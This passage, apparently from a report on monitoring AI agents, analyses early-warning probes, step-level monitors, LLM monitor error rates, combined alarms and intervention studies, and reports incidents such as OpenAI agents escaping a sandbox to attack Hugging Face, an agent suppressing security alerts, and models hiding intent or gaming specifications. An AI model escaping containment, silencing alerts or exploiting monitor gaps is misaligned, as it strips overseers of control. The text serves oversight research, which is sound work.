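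The researchers tried the protocol on repetitive text. A language model sometimes repeats itself in a loop until it reaches its length limit, here 4,096 tokens. They placed the onset at the first token of the first pass through the loop, before any repetition was visible. They then tested activation probes on three small open models, alongside a crude rule that raises an alarm only when a response hits the length limit.

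| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the length rule | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.9995 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.9994 | 0.9986 | 0.9916 |
| Probe's first alarms that came before the onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| The same for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Probe's median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

The length rule can never warn of a loop, because it raises an alarm only once the loop has filled the available space. Its AUROC is almost perfect because every loop reaches the limit and few healthy responses do. AUROC also barely separated the probes. Among 27 probes for Apertus, the ranking by AUROC agreed only weakly with the ranking by the share of text each probe flagged just before the onset (a rank correlation of 0.33, where 1 means the same order). AUROC uses each response's highest score, which usually occurs deep inside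 the loop.

De Negri and colleagues also trained probes together with small adjustments to a second copy of the model's layers. These probes flagged much more of the text before the loop but hardly changed how often the first alarm came before the onset. Across both kinds of probe, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the onset in Apertus and Llama, but after the onset for every probe in Mistral. The Mistral probes still detected 99% of loops, but they flagged the text just before a loop about as often as earlier text. This suggests that Mistral's activations may contain no readable sign of a loop until it begins.

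The lead times depend on where the researchers put the onset of a loop. If they had put it where a reader would first notice the repetition, every alarm would have looked earlier. The warnings also transferred poorly to prompts from two sources that the researchers had kept out of training, where only 20% of the Llama probe's first alarms and 12% of the Mistral probe's came before the onset. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after the point where a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may partly have been responding to length.

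Repetitive text is also very different from harmful intent, and De Negri and colleagues leave harmful content to future work. An overseer of agents can adopt their protocol but should not expect the same lead times, because a loop may build up over hundreds of tokens, while an agent may choose the wrong account in a single step.

### How far ahead to predict

Monitors for agents usually work step by step rather than token by token. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains monitors that update a risk estimate after each step. Each monitor estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within a set number of further steps, called the warning horizon, or at any later point if the horizon is unlimited. Training requires only the final outcome of each run. In a failed run, steps that fall within the horizon before the end count as dangerous, and earlier steps count as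 safe.

Each monitor's threshold was set to flag about 10% of successful runs. The table gives each monitor's recall, which is the share of failed runs it flagged before the end, and then its average lead, which is the percentage of the run remaining when it flagged the failure. Missed failures count as a lead of zero.

| Tasks | Horizon of 3 steps | Longest limited horizon | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
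| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 99.7%, lead 17% | 85.8%, lead 38% (15 steps) | 87.8%, lead 55% |
| Command line (TerminalBench) | 96.4%, lead 22% | 80.8%, lead 48% (37 steps) | 87.9%, lead 62% |
| Mixed tasks (SkillsBench) | 74.1%, lead 6% | 55.1%, lead 33% (32 steps) | 69.6%, lead 56% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 51.4%, lead 4% | 54.7%, lead 10% (9 steps) | 65.7%, lead 40% |

On the customer-service tasks, extending the horizon from 3 to 15 steps more than doubled the lead, but the share of failures missed rose from almost none to about 14%. In a 20-step run, the average lead would rise from about three steps to about eight. Huang and colleagues explain that a longer horizon labels more steps as dangerous, including many far from the failure. Those steps look more like steps in successful runs, so they are harder to separate with a threshold.

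This trade-off doesn't always hold. Recall rose with the horizon on the website tasks, and on all four sets a monitor with no limit did better on both measures than one with the longest limited horizon. But every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so a monitor with no limit might do well partly by learning which tasks agents usually fail. Huang and colleagues haven't tested their monitors on new tasks.

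They also measure lead back from the end of the run, not from the onset or the harm. In the refund example, an alarm at 10:15 would have a lead of 15 minutes, although the money left at 10:10. A detector can have high recall and still give even shorter warnings. In the same study, a simple anomaly detector flagged every failed run on three of the four sets of tasks, but its average lead was 4% to 8% of the run.

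### Alarms in the first fifth of a run

Two other studies seem to disagree about how early an agent's failure becomes predictable. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its monitor flagged 72% of failed runs within the first fifth of the run when GPT-4.1-mini handled retail customer service. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. Halfway through GLM-4.7's runs, the model's stated confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.560. A second model that read the transcript for signs such as repeated failed searches reached 0.680.

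TRACER calculates four quantities during a conversation: how improbable the model's words were according to its own probabilities, how closely a message repeats earlier ones, how far a tool's output differs in meaning from the request, and how far the user's reply differs from the agent's message. It weights these and takes the largest as the risk at that step. The score for the run combines the highest risk at any step with the average of the highest few, because Tayebati and colleagues believe that a few critical moments cause most failures.

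The 72% covers only failed runs. Tayebati and colleagues don't report how many successful runs the monitor flagged, and without that number the result could mean very little. In Li and colleagues' data, for example, treating any confidence below 90% at the halfway point as an alarm caught 96% of failures on average across their models and tasks. But only 64% of the alarms were right, which is only slightly more than the 62% of all runs that failed. These figures imply that the rule also flagged roughly 88% of successful runs, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

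TRACER's results contain a similar warning. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, an older uncertainty measure flagged 66.2% of failures in the first fifth of the run, even though its AUROC for whole runs was 0.556, close to chance. TRACER flagged 97.3% with an AUROC of 0.673. The AUROC can't be lower than the true-positive rate multiplied by the share of successful runs left unflagged. A score with those figures must therefore flag at least

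1 − 0.673/0.973 ≈ 31%

of successful runs. This minimum is approximate for TRACER, because the alarms came from a running score and the AUROC from the score for the whole run.

The disagreement is therefore partly a matter of definitions, since the 72% of failures caught and the AUROC of 0.560 measure different things. In the setting where TRACER flagged 72% of failures early, its AUROC for whole runs was 0.689, about the same as the outside monitor's 0.680 halfway through a web search.

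How well confidence predicts the outcome also depends on the task. Web-research agents often abandon one line of search for another, and their confidence in an abandoned search has little bearing on the final answer. On BrowseComp, the set of questions behind the 0.560 figure, Li and colleagues found at least one such switch in 87% of runs and an average of 8.5 per run. On questions of medium difficulty, the AUROC of GLM-4.7's confidence was 0.539 just before the last switch and 0.821 five steps after it. This doesn't help an overseer much during a run, because nobody knows yet which switch will be the last.

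A coding agent can't change course as freely, because its earlier commands have already altered files. On command-line tasks, agents switched about twice per run, and the AUROC of their confidence at the halfway point was between 0.655 and 0.781. Customer-service agents also change records as they work, so their failures may be easier to predict than those of web searchers. PrefixGuard supports this. Its monitor with no time limit flagged 87.8% of failures and only 10.8% of successes on the family of tasks that TRACER used, though it had seen those tasks in training.

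The wording of the confidence question probably doesn't explain why early ratings were weak. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues asked agents how likely each step was to find useful information, rather than asking about the final answer. But when they asked one model about the final answer, its early ratings were similarly weak. Stated confidence became useful only at the end of the run, where its average AUROC was 0.85.

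*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt very early alarms. The study used three language models to rate how relevant each turn in a failed conversation or agent run was to the failure. Across five sets of tasks, the models rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through (73% in customer-support conversations). The ratings could miss faint signs spread over many turns, but they suggest that an alarm in the first fifth is often triggered by something other than a visible mistake, such as a difficult request.

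False alarms are probably the main reason TRACER's result looks so much better, and the choice of tasks is probably a second. Tayebati and colleagues could settle this by publishing the share of successful runs that TRACER flagged in their first fifth. Even then, an overseer would need a threshold based on the number of steps so far, because at step four nobody knows whether the run will last 20 steps or 80.

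### Alarms that follow someone else's suspicion

A monitor can also seem to give early warning because it reacts to people who have already noticed the problem. One medical example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, who calculated the model's AUROC over different periods.

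| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All predictions | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before clinicians had acted on their own suspicion | 0.47 |

Clinicians who suspect sepsis may, for example, order a blood test or start antibiotics or fluids. Before they had taken any such step, the model did slightly worse than chance. Much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from the clinicians' own orders, and a warning based on those orders adds little to what the clinicians already suspected.

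An agent's transcript can contain similar clues, such as a customer writing "that isn't my account" or a tool rejecting a payment. TRACER uses the user's side of the conversation, and in the setting with the 72% result, signals from the simulated user alone predicted failure better than signals from the agent alone (AUROC 0.636 against 0.579). The user's confusion may therefore trigger some of its alarms. Such an alarm can still help if nobody else is watching, but the overseer should know how the monitor performs without these clues. They can find out by cutting each transcript at the first complaint, rejection or correction and recalculating the AUROC.

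### Enough time to act

For an alarm to prevent harm, it must satisfy at least this condition:

lead time > time to notice + time to judge + time to act.

Lead time here is measured from the alarm to the harm, or to the start of the failure if the overseer needs to prevent the failure itself. Suppose a reviewer at the retailer checks for alarms every 15 minutes, takes 8 minutes to read the transcript and decide, and needs 2 minutes to stop the payments. The response would then take 10 to 25 minutes, depending on how soon the reviewer sees the alarm.

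The 9:28 alarm comes 42 minutes before the payment, which is always early enough. The 9:50 alarm leaves 20 minutes, and the reviewer must see it within 10 to stop the payment. If the alarm is equally likely to come at any time between two checks, the reviewer sees it soon enough two-thirds of the time. A monitor that catches 80% of such mix-ups, always with 20 minutes to spare, would give the reviewer time to stop only about 53% of the wrong payments. An alarm at 10:02, 8 minutes before the payment, would always be too late.

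Late alarms reduce the expected benefit of a review, just as a reviewer's missed problems do. If only two-thirds of correct alarms arrive in time, an alarm needs a likelihood ratio one and a half times as high to justify a review as it would if they all did.

False alarms also use up lead time. If two of them are ahead of the real 9:50 alarm in the queue, the reviewer reaches it 16 minutes later, after the payment has gone out. Lowering the threshold produces earlier alarms but also more false ones, so an overseer may lose more time to the longer queue than they gain from the earlier warning.

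An overseer needs to know what share of all failures raise an alarm early enough for a response. The median lead time doesn't show this, because half of the alarms leave less time than that. For the Apertus probe, the share is 66% if any lead is enough, but only about 50% if the response takes as long as the model needs to write 172 tokens.

If a model writes 50 tokens a second, the median leads of 137 to 232 tokens in Apertus and Llama last about three to five seconds. That is too short for a human reviewer to respond, but a program could pause the model. In the refund example, software could likewise hold the payments as soon as the alarm sounds, so the reviewer could notice and judge the alarm after 10:10 without any money leaving. The alarm would then need a lead of only a few seconds, but every false alarm would delay correct refunds until the reviewer had dealt with it.

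## What makes a signal reliable, and how several combine

An alarm can come early enough and still be too unreliable to act on. The refund calculations used fixed error rates for each monitor, but in practice these rates depend on the threshold, the mix of cases and the version of the agent. How well a monitor's past record predicts the reliability of its next alarm depends on several conditions, and real monitors often meet only some of them.

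### Error rates at the threshold in use

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, measured the error rates of a widely used kind of monitor: a language model that reads another model's work and judges whether it misbehaved. They collected 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and paired each with a harmless response to the same request. The examples are of three kinds:

- Safety and permission violations, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request.
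- Sycophancy and bias, where a hint or social pressure leads a model to a wrong answer. The researchers kept only cases in which the same model had answered correctly without the hint.
- Specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how its work is judged, for example by inventing citations. Two experts had to agree on each case.

Twenty-two models judged all the responses. Their miss rates (the share of misbehaviour a monitor fails to flag) ran from below 10% to about 70%, and their false-positive rates varied about as widely. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed little but raised somewhat more false alarms, while GPT-oss-120b rarely flagged anything harmless. But many monitors did worse than others on both measures. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast had some of the best balances of the two. Most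 of the models cost under $10 per million output tokens, so more expensive monitors may do better.

Safety violations were the easiest for monitors to detect. Monitors missed a lot of sycophancy, probably because a hint can distort reasoning throughout a response without leaving any single sentence that reveals it, but they seldom raised false alarms about it. Results on specification gaming were in between and varied greatly across models.

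Yang and colleagues also tested a monitor that had to quote evidence for each accusation. It missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms about harmless responses. Changing a monitor's instructions can therefore trade one kind of error for the other, as moving a threshold does, so error rates measured with one set of instructions don't apply to the same model under another.

Error rates can differ widely between versions of the same small model, Qwen3-4B. Before extra training, it missed 59% of the insecure code. After training on code of this kind, it missed none and flagged only 3% of the harmless code. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 33, which is adequate for most of the decisions in the refund example. A version trained on sycophancy missed very few harmful responses of almost any kind, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless ones. Its alarms have a likelihood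 ratio of at most 1.6, so they provide little evidence despite the low miss rate.

### When harm becomes more or less common

Half of the responses in AutoMonitor-Bench are misbehaviour, so a much larger share of a monitor's alarms are right there than in ordinary use, where harm is rare. If a monitor learned to report probabilities from a half-and-half set like this one, the overseer has to correct them:

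odds in use = reported odds × (odds of harm in use ÷ odds of harm in training).

A reported probability of 90% means odds of 9:1. At a base rate of 1%, the correction multiplies those odds by 1/99, which gives 1:11, or about 8%.

The correction is exact as long as the harm changes in frequency but not in kind. If the retailer's mix-ups double because it has twice as many customers with similar names, the account monitor should still catch 70% of them. But suppose wrong refunds rise from 100 to 300 in 10,000 because a faulty data import has attached the wrong account to some orders. The monitor compares accounts with orders, so it catches only 10% of these new errors. In total, it catches 90 of the 300 wrong refunds and still flags 5% of the correct ones. An overseer who updates the base rate but keeps the old 70% would calculate that 30% of alarms are right, when only 16% are.

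### Situations unlike the tests

The version of Qwen3-4B trained to detect insecure code missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks, though an overseer who had tested it only on insecure code would have thought it nearly perfect. A monitor trained on a much broader collection of 153,581 examples still missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% for the original model. The trained monitor had apparently learned to treat anything unlike its training examples as harmless.

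Activation probes also often transfer poorly to unfamiliar inputs. Which inputs are unfamiliar depends on the monitor. A new topic may not affect a monitor that checks for mismatched accounts, but a new writing style could defeat one that checks for signs of doubt.

### Coverage and the meaning of silence

A lack of alarms from a monitor is evidence of safety only if the monitor was running and would have raised an alarm if the system had misbehaved. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the evaluations where its agents began the July attack on Hugging Face, so the lack of alarms gave no information about the agents' behaviour.

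Partial coverage is harder to notice. Diario TI also describes an outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. They found that between May and July, about 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed.

A gap like this matters more when the harm is concentrated in it. Suppose the account monitor never receives 10% of refunds. If wrong refunds are spread evenly, the likelihood ratio of silence rises from 0.32 to 0.39. If half of the wrong refunds are in that 10%, it rises to about 0.68. In the earlier example of customers with similar names, the retailer could release a refund only if that ratio was below 0.45, so with the uneven gap, the monitor's silence would no longer be enough to release one. Silence can also come from interference. The Straits Times' *OpenAI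 says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that one agent suppressed automatic security alerts.

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it now monitors every evaluation, every run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for its results) and every environment where the model can use tools.

### A stable link to the cause

The account monitor detects part of what makes a refund wrong, so it would still work if a new version of the agent wrote in a different style. The wording monitor relies on the agent sounding hesitant when it is about to make a mistake. If the retailer switches to a model that always sounds confident, that monitor may stop working even though refunds go wrong just as often.

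Training can also directly break the link between a signal and the behaviour it predicts. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising "bad thoughts" in a model's reasoning made the model hide its intent without stopping most of the misbehaviour.

### What can be measured before deployment

A developer can use labelled cases to measure a signal's false-positive and true-positive rates in advance. The false-positive rate is usually easier to measure because harmless cases are plentiful. Harmful cases are rare, so developers often have to stage them, as Yang and colleagues did when they wrote tasks with loopholes for models to exploit. The true-positive rate then describes how well the signal detects staged harm, which may be easier or harder to detect than real harm.

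For unfamiliar situations, the best available test is to keep one kind of misbehaviour out of the training data and see whether the monitor catches it. This can show that a monitor transfers badly, but not that it will catch a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access.

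OpenAI has also argued that some problems appear only across the full range of real use. It proposes looking for them in users' reactions, which a reasoning model can interpret even when the users haven't realised something went wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests, monitoring in training and deployment, and auditors who try to provoke failures.

A developer can partly check coverage beforehand by listing every route an action can take. But METR and Redwood found their gap in a system that was already running, so someone also has to count what the monitor receives. No one can measure in advance the future base rate or whether the next round of training will break a signal's link to the action, so the overseer has to keep checking a sample of cases after deployment.

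### Two alarms on one refund

An overseer whose monitors are unreliable may hope that two alarms together will be convincing. Suppose the retailer adds a second monitor with the same rates as the account monitor, so each flags 70% of wrong refunds and 5% of correct ones. One percent of refunds are wrong, so a single alarm raises the probability that a refund is wrong to 12.4%.

If the monitors' errors are independent, both flag 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of wrong refunds but only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of correct ones. Two alarms then raise the probability that a refund is wrong to 66%. If the second monitor instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, while their hits remain independent, both flag 2.5% of correct refunds, ten times as many, and two alarms raise the probability to only 16.5%. If the monitors are duplicates, the second alarm adds no information.

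The table gives the results for 10,000 refunds, with a wrong refund again costing $100 and a mistaken block $5.

| | Independent errors | Half of false alarms shared | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds flagged by both | 49 | 49 | 70 |
| Correct refunds flagged by both | 25 | 248 | 495 |
| Probability of harm after two alarms | 66% | 16.5% | 12.4% |
| Probability of harm after one alarm and one silence | 4.3% | 7.8% | Never occurs |
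| Loss if two alarms are needed to block | $5,224 | $6,338 | $5,475 |
| Loss if either alarm is enough to block | $5,726 | $4,613 | $5,475 |

If the two monitors' errors are independent, a single alarm no longer justifies a block, because the probability falls to 4.3% when the other monitor raises no alarm, just under the 4.8% threshold. The retailer should wait for both alarms before blocking, and the second monitor saves it only $251.

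The lowest loss in the table comes from monitors that share false alarms. Monitors that flag many of the same correct refunds flag fewer correct refunds in total (743 instead of 965), so a retailer that blocks on either alarm makes fewer mistaken blocks. Shared false alarms cause problems when an overseer treats the second alarm as independent confirmation. That overseer would put the chance of harm at 66% after two alarms and might shut the agent down, when the true chance was one in six.

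An overseer who acts when either monitor raises an alarm catches fewer wrong refunds if the monitors tend to miss the same ones. With independent errors, 9% of wrong refunds get past both monitors, but this rises to 15% if the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses.

An overseer should measure joint rates by running both monitors on the same cases and counting, not by multiplying the monitors' separate rates. Among 1,000 correct refunds, independent monitors would both flag two or three, and monitors that share half of their false alarms would both flag about 25, so a modest sample is enough to tell these possibilities apart. Shared misses take longer to measure because wrong refunds are rare.

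Monitors are likely to share errors when they have the same inputs or come from the same model. Two language models that read the same transcript can both misread the same ambiguous sentence. A check of the payment record is more likely to fail in different cases, so it can be a better addition than a second language model even if its error rates are higher.

### Evidence that accumulates

An overseer can also combine many readings from one monitor over time. In sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the overseer updates a likelihood ratio after each reading and stops when the ratio crosses a bound.

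Suppose the wording monitor checks every message the agent writes. It flags 20% of messages in tasks that will end in a wrong refund and 10% in other tasks. Each alarm doubles the ratio, and each message without an alarm multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. With the usual costs and base rate, blocking requires a ratio of 4.95. One alarm is too weak to justify a block, but three alarms in the first seven messages are just enough, since 2³ × 0.89⁴ is about 5.0.

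Wald's test also has a lower bound, at which the overseer stops checking and lets the task continue. To catch 80% of bad tasks and flag 5% of good ones, the bounds are approximately

upper bound = 0.80/0.05 = 16 and lower bound = 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21.

By Wald's approximations, the test takes an average of about 43 messages to reach a bound in a bad task and 37 in a good one. A test that used a fixed number of messages would need roughly 70 for the same error rates. Both tests are too slow for an agent that pays a refund after ten messages.

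Sequential testing also keeps false alarms from building up over a long task. If the monitor's rates are correct, the running ratio has at most a 1-in-20 chance of reaching 20 during a harmless task, however long it lasts.

That guarantee holds only if each reading adds new evidence. If a customer's odd phrasing causes one false alarm, it will probably cause more, and three such alarms may provide no more evidence than one. An overseer who multiplied three ratios of 2 would then believe the combined ratio was 8 when it was near 2.

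The test also assumes that a task is good or bad from the start, whereas an agent may go wrong halfway through. After 20 messages without an alarm, the ratio has fallen to about 0.09, and the monitor needs six alarms in a row to reach 4.95. In the 1950s, another statistician, E. S. Page, proposed resetting the ratio to its starting value whenever it falls below that value. Three alarms in a row are then enough at any time. But a harmless task will also reach the bound if it goes on long enough.

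### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI described a combination of this kind in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October. The company had expanded its internal monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. According to NDTV Profit, the system spends little computation on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious:

1. Activation probes screen the agent's activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the price of false alarms, and also sends on a random 5% of the activity they pass.
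2. A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in isolation to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records, then decides whether to alert a person.

Internal use of Codex and the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer.

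OpenAI uses the random sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, Diario TI reports. The sample does little to stop harm directly, since it catches only one in 20 of the cases the probes miss. It is mainly useful for estimating how many cases they miss, but the estimate is imprecise when harm is rare. If the probes missed 58 harmful sessions, there would be a 5% chance that the sample contained none of them. The estimate also depends on the model reviewer recognising the harmful sessions it receives.

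A chain of checks works like the retailer's rule of waiting for two alarms. Each layer removes false alarms but can also drop a correct one. Suppose, for illustration, that in a million sessions the probes flag 95% of harmful sessions and 10% of harmless ones, and that each of the next two layers confirms 90% of correct alarms and 5% of false ones. About 77% of harmful sessions would then lead to an alert, along with roughly 250 harmless ones. If the investigating agent instead confirmed half of the false alarms the reviewer passed on, there would be about 2,500 false alerts. OpenAI has not published figures for its detection rates, so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation with real numbers.

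The reviewer and the investigator are both AI systems reading much the same record, so they probably share mistakes. Fortune (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack from outside OpenAI, found the AI-written analysis of it often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Explaining a long, complicated incident is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so this finding doesn't show that the reviewers fail to flag problems. But it makes the comparison with network logs more valuable, because those logs don't depend on a model's reading of the transcript.

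OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents monitoring as one part of "defense in depth", alongside alignment training, isolated environments and safeguards that block actions. Unlike the layers inside the monitoring system, these protections must all fail before harm occurs, so each one can make up for another's failure. In July, the agents got out of their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them) in a type of evaluation where the behaviour monitors were off, so those monitors couldn't make up for the sandbox's failure.

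False alarms also limit when people can respond. High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes where paging is switched on. According to Diario TI, only alerts from training the most advanced models can page a responder at any hour. Paging for other traffic is limited to working hours, and it is off for internal use of Codex. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause it whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

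### The replay of the July incident

OpenAI tested the expanded system on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given responders enough time to step in.

The replay shows that the new system can recognise this attack, as any adequate system must, but it provides little evidence about the next one. OpenAI strengthened the monitoring after studying the July incident, so the replay tested the system on a case that had informed its design. Even if the incident had been drawn at random from all future attacks, one success in one attempt would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 5%. A replay of one attack also gives no false-positive rate, which overseers need to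 judge how likely it is that an alert indicates a real attack.

No outside check of the result has been published either. METR and Redwood tested the version in use until 21 July, before the expansion. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* similarly concludes that the company's other protections, the guardrails it uses in production, would have detected the incident as unsafe. Both claims are about an attack whose course was already known.

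The 30-hour margin also depends on when the alert goes out. The July attack began during an evaluation, and under the paging rules Diario TI describes, alerts from evaluations reach people only in working hours. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, and the agents could keep running in that time unless an automatic pause had already stopped them.

A live case from September is better evidence. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today reports that the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. Nobody had tuned the monitors to this particular escape, but it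 resembled the start of the July attack, which was also an escape to the internet. OpenAI could also report only an escape that someone had noticed, so any that the monitors missed would not appear in the record.

There were warnings before the July attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued.

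## Whether acting on a warning improves the outcome

Acting on a correct warning doesn't always improve the outcome. Suppose a monitor correctly warns that the retailer's agent is about to pay the wrong customer, and the retailer blocks the payment. The agent may then pay a different wrong customer, or tell the right one that the money is on its way. It might also have caught the mismatch itself one step later, in which case the block prevented no harm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which depends only partly on a monitor's error rates.

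### Recoveries and disruptions

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict when an agent's run would fail. The model had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning to the agent's context. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

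On a set of general-knowledge questions, an agent using the model MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without intervention and 38% of the time when the system undid its flagged actions. An agent using GLM-4.7 succeeded 70.3% of the time in both conditions. The predictor was somewhat less accurate for MiniMax (an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.97 for GLM), and MiniMax also recovered after fewer of the interventions (12%, compared with 25% for GLM).

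Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that become successes with the intervention, and d the share of successes that become failures. The change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d,

so intervening helps only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. That gives a threshold of 82%, so Vasudev and colleagues predicted a benefit. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Intervention helped here partly because the agent had so few successes to disrupt.

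The values of r and d are hard to interpret, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by chance. An agent that solved a random 11% of tasks on each attempt would, on a second try, fail 89% of the tasks it had solved the first time, even if nobody intervened. A d of 56% therefore doesn't mean that the interventions ruined 56% of the successful runs. The net change is still a fair estimate of the interventions' effect, because chance gains and losses cancel out on average.

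### What a blocked action would have done

An overseer can't run the same real payment both with and without stepping in. A retailer that blocks every flagged refund sees how the other refunds turn out, but not what would have happened if it had allowed the blocked ones. Comparing the two groups is misleading because the flagged cases were already more likely to end badly. Even if 60% of the tasks where an overseer steps in end badly, compared with 5% of the rest, stepping in may have helped a lot.

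The retailer could make a fair comparison by ignoring a random share of its alarms. That is reasonable when a mistake costs $100, but not when it could destroy a company's backups. For serious harms, the overseer needs to try both acting on the alarm and ignoring it in a copy of the situation.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a test of this kind. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and correct stock records. The simulation always responds to the same actions in the same way, so the researchers can return to any point in a finished run. They score an intervention in five steps:

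1. Restore the exact state before the chosen step, checking that every earlier result comes out identical.
2. Carry out a replacement for the agent's action and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent continue alone, five times, and count the successes.
4. Restore the state again, repeat the agent's *original* action, and let it continue another five times.
5. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

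If the agent succeeds in four of five attempts after the replacement and in one of five after its original action, the intervention scores 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Agents often recover without help, and a supervisor would get credit for those recoveries if step 4 were skipped. When Canale and Soulis repeated the agent's own action at a random step of a failed run, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

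In one example, a correct alarm led to a harmful intervention. An agent had issued a series of refunds for late deliveries and failed only because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each proposed one correction after being shown the run and told it had failed. Nine replaced the email, after which the agent succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one of five without the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead raised the refund issued one step earlier from €2.66 to €12.26. None of the five continuations then succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund. Some failures may also need more than one correction, since five of the 62 failed runs in the test never succeeded after any model's single correction.

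### Explaining a failure and preventing it

ReplayRCA also has a live track, in which a supervisor model monitors a run while its outcome is still unknown. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor can let the agent proceed or replace the action with another. It may intervene only once per run. Canale and Soulis used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success, and deducted 5 points for every intervention, including useful ones.

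| Supervisor | Net score | Failing runs where it intervened | Effect on failing runs | Successful runs where it intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 |

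GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both intervened on every failing run and on three successful ones. Their scores differ only because DeepSeek's replacements worked better. The gap between DeepSeek and Gemini is too small to rank them.

Intervening in successful runs did almost no damage, because the agents usually finished the task anyway. The main drawback was the 5-point penalty, so the net scores depend heavily on how common failure is. In this test, 71% of runs were failing. If only 1% were failing and the other rates stayed the same, Gemini 3.8 Flash would roughly break even and GPT-6.1 Sol would lose about a third of a point per run.

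GPT-6.1 Sol did much better at explaining the same failures afterwards. When it saw a whole run and knew that the run had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, which wasn't clearly worse than the best of the 13 models. Its live interventions on those runs were about 14.5 points less effective, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

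The gap probably doesn't arise because the live track offers fewer moments to choose from. In 90% of its valid explanations after the fact, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a step where a live supervisor could also have acted. But when it watched live, it tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After reading, the agent still had to make the later decision and could repeat its mistake. An overseer who chose a monitor for its good explanations of past incidents could therefore end up with one that intervenes poorly.

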